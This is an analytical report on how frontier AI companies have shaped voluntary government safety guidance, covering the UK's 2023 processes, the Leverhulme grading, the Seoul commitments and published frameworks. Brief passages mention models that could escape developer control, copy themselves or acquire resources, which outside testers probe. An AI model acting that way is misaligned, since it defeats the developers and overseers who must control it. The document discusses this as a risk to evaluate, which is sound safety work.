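# Industry influence on government guidance for frontier AI safety, and what it means for grading companies

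## What government guidance on frontier AI safety is, and how companies can shape it

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models, and a frontier developer is a company that builds them. The best known are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on their own. The same abilities could help criminals mount cyberattacks or let a model escape its developer's control. Since 2023, several governments have published guidance on how developers should manage these risks, most of it not legally binding. Outside groups still grade the companies against such guidance, much of which the companies helped write.

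The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a model can drop out of the class as more capable ones are released. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier AI as AI whose capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety.

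At least twelve developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. In most frameworks, the company names the dangers it will watch for, such as help with cyberattacks, and describes in advance the level of ability at which a model would need special handling. It then tests its models for those abilities. If a model crosses the threshold, the company commits to a further step, such as tightening security around the model's files or, in the extreme, halting development or release. Who decides varies by company. At Anthropic, as Ziosi and colleagues describe, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together judge whether certain measures suffice. Frameworks also leave much unspecified, often including why a threshold sits where it does. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found commitments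 so vague that an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them.

Government guidance is a document in which a government, or experts it appointed, sets out what developers should do without binding them by law. For example, the UK government wrote that nobody should read its 2023 document as "government policy that must be enacted", and that companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them. Guidance becomes negotiated guidance when the drafters work out the wording partly with the companies it addresses.

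### Why guidance without legal force matters

A developer can ignore guidance without breaking the law, but other people need a list of practices to judge companies against, and few of them can write one from scratch. The UK government said its list would help others to "understand, interpret and compare" company policies. Raters can turn such a list into a scorecard. A hospital or ministry that buys an AI service cannot inspect the model's safeguards itself, but it can ask whether the supplier follows the guidance. Smaller developers may look to the same practices. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects leading firms' practices to become the benchmark for the rest of the industry.

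Companies have good reason to care about the wording of voluntary guidance, because it can also become law or help them show that they comply with existing law. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs and follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, with less paperwork than by other means. However, signatories get no legal presumption of conformity, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge noted in *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In the United States, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was weighing whether to give its own voluntary accord legal force.

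Four documents form the main sequence:

- **27 October 2023.** The UK government publishes *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of nine safety processes, days before it hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
- **21 May 2024.** At a summit in Seoul, companies agree to publish and follow safety frameworks; the text is in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
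- **10 July 2025.** The Code appears, the work of 13 independent experts (the Code chairs), with a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models.
- **29 September 2026.** Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that, as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported, makes self-regulation official policy.

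### Regulatory capture

Excessive industry influence is usually called regulatory capture, the process by which rules come to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). In Stigler's account, established firms want strict rules, such as licensing requirements, because they keep newcomers out. Later scholars extended the idea to firms that want weak rules or none.

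Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, defined regulatory capture more narrowly. Their definition, which The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reproduces, requires that regulation turn "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward the industry's interests, and that the industry's own intent and action bring this about. They made it narrow because most people who allege capture never make a rigorous causal case. In the book's conclusion, they add that capture comes in degrees, so "captured or not?" is often a poor question to ask of a rule.

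The most useful study of how companies influence AI policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each with AI policy experts. The interviewees were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them in the United States. The researchers invited nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Each interviewee saw a table of possible channels of influence and said which ones mattered most in AI policy.

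Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means shaping which problems officials think about and which solutions they consider. A company can do this by publishing a safety policy before any government has one, and interviewees named Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. It can also choose the metrics by which others judge safety, or steer a political argument into technical detail, where its own engineers know most. Advocacy through private meetings, briefings and dinners came up in 13 interviews. Academic capture, in which companies sway researchers through funding and access to computing power, came up in ten. Information management, which includes withholding facts that officials need about models, came up in nine. Social or technical status and influence over the media each came up in seven.

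Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, though many worried about how much influence industry had. The majority feared weak regulation or none, the reverse of Stigler's case. Only three discussed companies using the rules against competitors.

The counts show how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how much the channel changed any policy. The sample was small and not random, and Wei and colleagues looked only for harmful influence. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that drew on 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. It found 249 instances of capture patterns, and the most common involved stories such as "regulation stifles innovation", or disputed readings of existing law. This method can detect only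 influence that reached print, so it would miss most bargaining over single clauses in closed meetings.

### Three routes into a voluntary text

Most writing on regulatory capture focuses on binding rules. Companies can shape guidance through three routes that deserve separate attention, and one company may use all three on the same document.

One way companies shape guidance is by having their existing practices copied. Officials who must write quickly about a new technology start from what companies already do. Of the nine processes on the UK's 2023 list, six were ones that many leading companies had committed to that July. After the Seoul summit, *Common elements*, by the evaluation group METR, pointed to three company policies, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that contained the elements listed in the Seoul commitments. Copying needs no lobbying and may be sensible, since a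 practice that a company already follows is at least feasible. It also benefits the company being copied. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large firms may want their existing practices written into regulation, which spares them new spending on compliance and obliges competitors to match them.

Companies can also shape guidance through privileged access to the drafters. Official accounts of these documents nearly all mention wide consultation, but it is hard to tell from a long list of participants who was present when the wording changed. According to the European Commission's press release *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), more than 1,000 stakeholders gave input to the Code. Model developers also had provider workshops, which were meetings with the Code chairs that excluded other participants. For the Seoul commitments, it is even harder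 to distinguish the drafters from the companies being addressed. In a UK government press release, South Korea's Minister Lee described the commitments as "established by global AI companies in collaboration with the governments" of the two host countries. The UK's website classifies them as guidance, while *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists them as a private-sector company's proposal.

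Companies can also influence a voluntary code by threatening not to sign it. A code that the main developers refuse embarrasses the government behind it, so companies have bargaining power that they would lack against a statute. This tactic fits poorly into Wei and colleagues' scheme. Their nearest category is private threats against officials, which they left out of their discussion as less relevant to the United States. The strength of the threat depends on whether a law backs the code. A company that refuses the Code must still obey the AI Act and prove its compliance some other way, whereas one that refuses a purely voluntary pact has no further obligations. Some companies have declined to sign all or part of the Code. The European Commission lists xAI as a signatory of only the safety and security chapter, and does not list Meta at all. These refusals don't show that either company made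 a threat, since a refusal can influence the drafters only if they hear of it while they can still change the text.

### What counts as evidence of influence

Suppose a draft gives outside testers six weeks with each new model. A developer asks the drafters for two weeks, and the final version allows two. Because the change followed the request and matches it, it is evidence, though not proof, that the company influenced the text. The university groups that run such tests may have asked for the same thing. Even if the developer did influence the text, it may have done so by showing that a thorough test takes ten days, in which case the change improved the guidance.

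The inference is stronger if nobody else made the request, if others asked for the opposite and lost, if the final wording follows the company's, or if someone who was present describes the exchange. It is weakest when the only evidence is that the text suits the companies. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) cite Carpenter for the same warning that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture.

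Research on ordinary US rulemaking, where agencies must publish their proposals and consider written comments from anyone, gives further reason for caution. The computational studies that Tran and colleagues review find weak associations at best between what commenters request and what final rules contain. Love examined 854 federal rules and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where agencies cited comments, they did not change the binding text. Other work in the same review does find that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence. Tran and colleagues also analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, which counts against the idea that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical material. But all of these findings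 concern public comments, and private workshops leave no comparable public record.

Comparing drafts can also miss influence. If officials start from a company's published framework, the first draft already contains the company's preferences, so later changes won't reveal them. A European expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the stage before any draft exists was potentially the most important, because it determines what the draft looks like. A record of requests and changes can therefore understate the influence of a company whose preferences were in the first draft. It can also overstate the influence of a company that requested what the drafters already intended.

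Proof that companies influenced guidance is not enough to prove capture. Developers know things about their models that no ministry knows, and guidance that ignored this knowledge would probably be worse. Reiss (2014) argues that close ties between regulator and industry can improve the regulator's information, raise compliance and prevent unintended consequences. But people with expertise also tend to have an interest in the outcome. The former staffer recalled a congressional hearing at which witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange, themselves former senior officials, mixed useful information with points that served the company. Anyone alleging capture has to show that the public came off worse, and people disagree about what the public wants from AI regulation. The experts in the 2024 interviews named 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the conversations.

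### Floor and ceiling

The floor is the least a company must do to follow a piece of guidance. A ceiling problem arises when a rater grades companies only against the guidance. A company that does everything in the document then earns full marks, and the grade cannot reflect anything the document omits, including clauses that the drafters dropped at the companies' request. A rater can instead use criteria that go beyond current practice. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* does this, and under its criteria a company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median for the twelve developers.

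## The United Kingdom's 2023 safety processes and the first grading against them

In September 2023, a few weeks before the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan asked leading frontier developers to publish their safety policies. The request covered nine areas, including model testing, security, information sharing and controls on training data. Anthropic replied in a letter dated 5 October. *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* consists of the same answers. On 27 October, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their policies. The same day, the government released its own list of practices, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, under the same nine headings. A seventh company, Inflection, joined late.

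Anthropic therefore knew the headings, and officials had at least one company's answers, at least three weeks before the list came out. The UK government also acknowledges that it showed the document to the companies before publication, but it does not record what they asked for or whether it changed any wording in response.

Even the scope of the original request is uncertain. Google DeepMind's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes a request about seven areas, not nine. The government described two of its nine processes, on preventing misuse and auditing training data, as additions to what companies had already promised. Officials may have first asked about the other seven and added these two later. If so, they added them quickly, because Anthropic's letter of 5 October covered all nine.

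The government wrote that it had "collaborated and engaged with" research institutes, academics, companies and civil society throughout the drafting. In the acknowledgements, it thanked ten contributors, none of them AI developers, for help such as commenting on drafts and suggesting practices. The ten include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, RAND, a group of four Oxford academics, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities. But companies could influence the document without editing it, because much of its content came from texts they had already written or agreed to.

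### The origin of responsible capability scaling

The first process on the list, responsible capability scaling, is the threshold-based approach found in most safety frameworks. It includes preparations to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. In the UK Government's accompanying press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, officials described the process as something several companies were "already putting into action".

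Only Anthropic had published such a policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels and places the models of that time at level 2. A model reaches level 3 if it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic described a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At level 3, the company must have security that would probably defeat any thief other than a state, and it may not deploy the model until expert testers have tried and failed to get its help in causing a catastrophe. The company must pause if its safety work falls behind.

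The UK list has the same basic parts: thresholds, safeguards tied to each threshold, and preparations to pause. But it covers a wider range of harms, including fraud. It also calls for companies to tell the authorities when a model reaches a threshold, and again before deployment, once the safeguards are in place.

The idea did not start at Anthropic. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive credited ARC with suggesting such policies first (Amodei, 2023). Anthropic also credited ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, with originating the framework when it announced its policy. The team later became METR, whose *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives the same history. Anthropic's policy also names emerging proposals from the UK, EU and US governments as an inspiration, so influence ran in both directions. ARC both advised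 Anthropic and contributed to the UK document, so officials could have learned of the idea from ARC without anyone at Anthropic lobbying for it.

Anthropic supplied a worked example at the right time. Amodei said that he had spent 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months, which suggests that the work began around June, well before Donelan's request. He called such policies a "prototype" for regulation and hoped that governments would take the best elements of each company's version, though he did not want Anthropic's text copied into law. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its answer to the UK on this point, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for the idea and said that every frontier developer should adopt it. For Carpenter and Moss, capture requires intent by the industry and harm to the public interest. Here a company openly stated its intent to influence regulation,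 but nothing in this history shows that the public interest suffered.

Other developers were further behind. OpenAI (2023) told the UK that it was still developing its own version, the Preparedness Framework. It did have a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with Microsoft, which had to approve the release of models above a certain capability and had already reviewed GPT-4. The government may have had arrangements like this in mind when it wrote "several".

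### Where the government asked for more

Six of the other eight processes follow commitments that companies had made to the White House in July 2023. Meta wrote in its reply to the UK that these commitments were "built with input from leading AI companies" and reflected things it had been building into its products for years. The companies had therefore helped shape the text that British officials started from.

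The officials then made it much more demanding. Under the July wording that Meta quotes, companies would "work toward" sharing information about risks with governments and one another. In the UK list, officials ask companies to explain to the authorities, before training a model, why the training run does not pose an unacceptable risk, and to report near-misses, including those involving unreleased models. They also expanded a July promise to invest in protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) into eight security practices, which cover suppliers, staff screening and plans for responding to an attack.

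External assessment shows a similar difference. OpenAI reported that it had given ARC early access to GPT-4, to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The UK government wanted outside testers to have:

- enough time, and more of it as models become riskier or harder to test;
- the ability to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further;
- versions of the model without its safety measures;
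- related models of different sizes, so that testers can forecast what a larger one might do;
- permission to discuss their results, with some restrictions.

These conditions matter because a tester who sees only the finished product cannot tell how dangerous the model would be if someone stole it and removed the safeguards.

The two processes the government added went further still. It suggested that companies let outsiders audit their training data. To address misuse, it wanted companies to be able to withdraw a model quickly and to practise doing so.

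The wording is gentle throughout. Companies "could" do many of these things, or should "consider" them, and they may redact commercially sensitive information from their public reports. This wording suits the companies, but that is weak evidence that they asked for it, because a government that wanted to offer a range of options had its own reasons to write this way.

### The summit's critics and the government's reasons

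On 30 October, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners accused the government of letting large technology companies dominate the summit. The Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group coordinated their open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. The signatories wrote that the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities most affected by AI, according to Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* reports that they also criticised the summit for dwelling on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted attention to present harms, such as algorithms that fire workers or profile loan applicants unfairly.

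The letter was about the summit's guest list and agenda, not the wording of the safety processes. The evidence on the wording is mixed for the critics. The ten contributors whom the government thanked include no trade union and none of the three coordinating groups. But the processes do include companies testing their models for bias and studying effects on employment, subjects that the summit largely left aside.

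Others shared the concern. The lawyers Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown noted in *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* that no regulators attended the summit. In February 2024, a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Sunak later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. In its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, Acoba, the committee that reviews former ministers' jobs, called him the driving force behind the summit. But he took the Anthropic job after leaving office, so it is not evidence about how officials wrote the 2023 list.

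The government gave several reasons for working closely with developers. Its guide to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), stressed that the abilities of new models are hard to predict, sometimes even for their developers. In the safety processes, officials added that developers knew far more about their systems than anyone who oversaw them, so the government needed companies to disclose information. Sunak thought it too early to legislate, and asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". Donelan hoped that openness would raise public trust and so encourage people to use AI, which the companies also wanted for commercial reasons.

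Officials also defended the summit's narrow agenda, arguing that other national and international processes were already dealing with bias, misinformation and job losses. They limited attendance to about 100 people to keep the discussion focused, but consulted more widely beforehand. Donelan held a roundtable with civil society groups, and the government partnered with four organisations on official events, including the industry body techUK. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament mentions feedback from "hundreds of UK stakeholders".

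Sunak also denied that the government would let companies "mark their own homework". He announced a public AI Safety Institute to test models before and after release, and pointed to £100 million already invested in the taskforce it grew out of. The institute was a serious answer to one part of the criticism, because a government that can test models itself depends less on what companies tell it, but it did not address the complaint about who had set the agenda.

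### The Leverhulme Centre grading

Within days of the list's publication, a group of 15 researchers had graded the six companies against it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues published the results in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, through Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The graders included researchers from Oxford and Cambridge, forecasters, experts on AI regulation and people who worked on language model security. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the first author, now chairs the EU AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcing the Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

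The group counted 42 practices under the nine headings. A company received two points for each practice that its published policy met, one for each that it may have met, and none for each that it failed, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked every score. The group then converted percentages into letter grades, with an A for 90% or above and an F for anything below 50%.

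| Company | Score | Grade | What the graders praised | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Responsible capability scaling | Training data controls |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Internal review of requests to use data | Responsible capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Security | Responsible capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Safety research | Responsible capability scaling |
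| Amazon | 58% | E | Physical security of data centres | Reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | F | Safety research | Security of model weights, misuse monitoring |

OpenAI's score is only about one point out of 84 below those of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the order in the middle of the ranking means little. The equal weighting of the 42 practices matters more. Eight concern security and one concerns access for outside testers, so a company could refuse such testers entirely and lose only two of the 84 points, or 2.4%.

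The graders also treated the items on the government's list as best practices that companies should be following. The government had offered the list as a "potential menu" and conceded in its press release that nobody had yet established best practices for frontier AI safety. The graders' approach was a reasonable use of a document meant to help outsiders compare companies, but it meant that companies lost points for declining options that the government had left to their judgement. The clearest example is Meta, which released model weights for anyone to download. The government itself acknowledged that many of its measures against misuse are unavailable to companies that do this, so Meta's F partly reflected its decision to release weights openly.

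The scores measured what companies had written, not what they did. The graders suspected that Anthropic had misread the heading on data controls as referring only to data from its users, and so had left out its practices on training data. Anthropic had written its answers by 5 October, when it may have seen only the nine headings and not the 42 practices beneath them. Some other companies' low marks could have the same cause. Every company met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suggested the government had worded too vaguely.

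### What the shortfall shows about capture

The companies had helped to inform this guidance, yet they scored between 48% and 82% against it. If they had controlled the wording, they would have been very unlikely to produce a list on which the best of them earned a B.

The areas where companies lost points also count against the idea that they controlled the text. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues give two examples of practices that no company met: outside scrutiny of training data and preparation for rapid withdrawal of a model. Both come from processes that the government added to the July commitments. No company did especially well on sharing information with governments either, and there officials had asked for far more than the July commitment to "work toward" it. These are only a few items out of 42, but they suggest that companies struggled most where the government had departed from wording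 they had already accepted.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost most of their points on responsible capability scaling, a process that closely resembled Anthropic's published policy. When graders scored companies against the UK's list, Anthropic benefited from having moved first and its rivals looked worse. This is the advantage over competitors that the former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues. But the result would be the same if Anthropic had simply prepared more carefully than the others.

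Companies could also have captured the policy without controlling the text. A demanding item in a voluntary list places little burden on a company, which can ignore it and accept a poor grade. A binding law would have been a much greater burden, and Sunak had said the UK would not rush to pass one. Developers may therefore have been content with ambitious guidance as long as it stayed voluntary. This is an inference from their interests, since Sunak gave his own reasons for waiting and the government's account of the drafting contains no sign of a bargain.

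The grading also had a ceiling problem, since the government admitted that there were "valuable measures not yet considered" in its list.

### A review that rejected the government's list

Just before the summit opened, a writer on an online forum reviewed both the government's request and the companies' replies. The writer noted that the Leverhulme graders had asked only whether the policies satisfied the government, not whether they were good. This is an early case of a reviewer refusing to use the government's standard, and later raters of AI companies have faced the same choice.

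The reviewer found most of the nine areas reasonable but objected to some of the assumptions behind them. Under responsible capability scaling, a company keeps building stronger models and stops only when it sees a warning sign. The reviewer wanted the default to be that a company builds nothing stronger unless it really needs to. The government had also asked companies to research and address emerging risks. The reviewer thought this implied that developers could fix problems as they went along, and gave little weight to the possibility that they would have to abandon their whole approach.

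The reviewer considered the lack of independent risk assessment the most serious omission. The review proposed a panel of actuaries to estimate the danger each company posed, separately from the benefits it offered. In principle, the company would then pay the public a premium for that risk. Governments would also limit computing power, monitor advanced chips and halt the development of better ones. They would need a plan for when leading companies said they could not safely continue while smaller groups were close behind.

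The complaint about independent assessment is only partly fair to the full UK document, which recommends independent audits and outside testing of models. But officials left each company to judge the overall risk and decide how much to accept. They suggested that companies consult others about their thresholds, but did not propose that anyone else set them.

Using a different standard had little effect on the ranking. The reviewer put Anthropic first, then OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A colleague who had read the replies more closely judged OpenAI about equal to Anthropic and kept the rest of the order. Anthropic also had the highest Leverhulme score, and Amazon and Meta had the lowest. The assessments differed much more on how good the policies were. Anthropic's policy scored 82% against the government's list, but the reviewer thought that no company's policy was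 close to adequate.

Much of that gap comes from the reviewer's belief that any work towards AI smarter than humans carried an unacceptable risk. On that view, hardly any policy short of stopping could pass, so the standard does little to help a buyer or official choose among companies that are all going ahead. The case for independent assessors does not depend on this belief, because an official who was optimistic about AI could still want someone other than the developer to estimate the risk.

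The colleague raised a problem with any grading of written policies. One company offered up to $15,000 to people who reported security flaws and another offered up to $20,000, but it was unclear whether the difference mattered or how to judge a company that gave no figure. The colleague concluded that a meaningful evaluation would have to examine the companies' past actions and their statements elsewhere.

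## The 2024 Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies had accepted. The UK government had not asked any company to agree to its 2023 list. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself.

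The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the first signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined days before the French summit.

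### What the text leaves to the company

The commitments consist of eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. In paragraphs I to V, on managing risk, companies commit to assess a model's dangers throughout its life, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how their safeguards will keep a model within those thresholds, plan what to do if it exceeds them, and keep improving these methods. Paragraph VI, on accountability, commits them to assign the staff and resources this work needs. Paragraphs VII and VIII cover transparency towards governments and the public.

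Under paragraph II, in AGORA's copy of the text, each company sets its own thresholds. It "should" take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". The home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters, so the clause gives British officials no particular standing with an American developer. A company may base its thresholds on what a model can do, estimates of risk, its safeguards, where it deploys the model or other factors. It should also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. But the text doesn't limit how high a threshold may be. A company could promise to stop only when a model can design and produce a pandemic virus without human help, and still satisfy this paragraph.

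The company also judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under paragraph IV, signatories continue developing and deploying a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". They should consider results from independent evaluators and governments, again "as appropriate", but no outsider has to agree with the company's conclusion.

Companies may withhold from publication details that could make a model more dangerous, and commercial secrets whose disclosure would harm them too much relative to the benefit to society. Companies also judge this balance themselves. They should share the withheld details with trusted actors, such as their home governments, where appropriate. Under Paragraph VIII, companies agree to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess their risks and check that they follow their frameworks, so a company that involves no outsiders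 can comply by saying so.

In the preamble, the signatories note that their approaches "may evolve", in which case they will publish the changes and their reasons.

### Comparison with the policies companies already had

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a safety framework by the time of the summit. METR surveyed all three in August 2024 and described what they had in common. Most of the Seoul text corresponds to something in that description.

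| Subject | Seoul commitments | The three policies, as METR described them |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of tests | Before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Typically before deployment, during training and after deployment |
| Thresholds | Levels of severe risk that count as intolerable | Dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks |
| Safeguards | Changes to a model's behaviour, security for unreleased weights | Measures against misuse, stronger security for weights |
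| Stopping | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | Conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards fall short |
| Outside oversight | An explanation of how outsiders take part, "if at all" | An intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards |
| Revision | Allowed, with public reasons | Allowed as understanding improves |

The Seoul promise to stop most closely resembles Anthropic's 2023 policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. The Seoul wording is blunter, and it gives home governments a role in setting thresholds. METR does not list such a role among the common elements of the three policies, so officials may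 have added it themselves.

The commitments therefore required little new work from these three companies. The other thirteen had to write a type of framework that their competitors had designed.

The text also covers much less than the UK's own list from seven months earlier. It omits the requests that companies tell the authorities when a model reaches a threshold and that they give outside testers a version of the model without its safety measures. The signatories promised only "to work toward" sharing information, returning to the wording of July 2023. But the companies used firmer verbs, writing "will" and "commit" where the UK's list had "could" and "consider".

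One explanation for the difference is that the Seoul text needed signatures from sixteen companies, while the 2023 list needed none. Any company could have refused to sign, so the governments had a reason to stay close to wording that companies had already accepted.

### What is known about the negotiation

Very little is known about how the Seoul commitments were drafted. No earlier versions, list of company requests, minutes or other drafting records are public, so any claim about companies' influence on the wording is an inference.

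The statements released with the announcement conflict on who wrote the text. South Korea's Minister Lee credited the companies, working with the two governments. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, thanked the governments for "developing a framework", and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, praised their leadership in establishing the commitments. The UK government said the two governments had "secured commitment" from the companies, which could mean that they wrote the text or only that they collected the signatures.

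Company statements show which parts the signatories liked. Anna Makanju of OpenAI compared the commitments to her company's Preparedness Framework and said she was "particularly glad" of their emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops. That emphasis also allows a company to change its policy later. But she may have been welcoming a clause that someone else proposed.

The resemblance to company policies has other possible explanations. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and the UK put it first on its own list that October. Officials could have drawn the Seoul text from those sources without any request from companies. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs, always in a company's favour, but diplomats often use it when industry isn't involved.

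### The case for letting companies set the thresholds

The governments had good reason to leave thresholds to the companies in 2024, because they did not know enough to set them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto who welcomed the commitments, said that the public and government leaders "lack visibility" into the risks of frontier models. More than a year later, experts who took part in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) did not agree on what companies should do when a model breaches a threshold, and they were divided over whether to define thresholds by the computing power used in training. METR noted in March 2025 that there was no consensus on what counts as an acceptable level of risk.

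The other defence of the commitments is that they were signed by companies from the United States, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. No single government could have bound all of these companies by law. Fewer might have signed a stricter text, and those that didn't sign would have had no duty even to explain themselves.

Some supporters also saw the commitments as a first step. Dan Hendrycks, then xAI's safety adviser, said they would help lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation", and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. The next day, countries set a goal of developing proposals with companies, civil society and academics before the French summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

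This defence better supports letting developers propose thresholds than letting them make the final decision. A developer may know best how much its model would help someone build a weapon, but that doesn't entitle it to decide how much of the risk other people should bear. A government that cannot set a threshold itself can still insist on independent checks of whether a developer keeps to its own threshold.

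An earlier agreement had already given some reason to doubt unchecked promises. Four developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit to let the UK test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico reported that April that three of the four had not yet provided access. The responsible department told Computer Weekly that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

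### Who has published a framework

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two signatories are IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The total was still twelve in early 2026, when Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, counted Anthropic and eleven others.

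Some of the published frameworks omitted elements that the Seoul text calls for. METR checked the twelve for nine common elements in the December 2025 edition of its survey. All twelve covered deployment safeguards, accountability and how the policy would change over time. Nine defined thresholds in terms of capabilities, although the Seoul text also permits other kinds. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six did both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Fewer than a third of the signatories had therefore turned the central Seoul promise into a full company policy. METR's count used the version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced two months later.

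METR recorded whether an element was present but did not judge its quality, so a vaguely worded element could still count. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found vague wording of this kind in the frameworks.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI had no finished framework at the deadline. In xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), dated 10 February, the company put off choosing its benchmarks and thresholds for malicious use until "a future version". That version appeared on 20 August 2025, and it contained an unusually clear rule.

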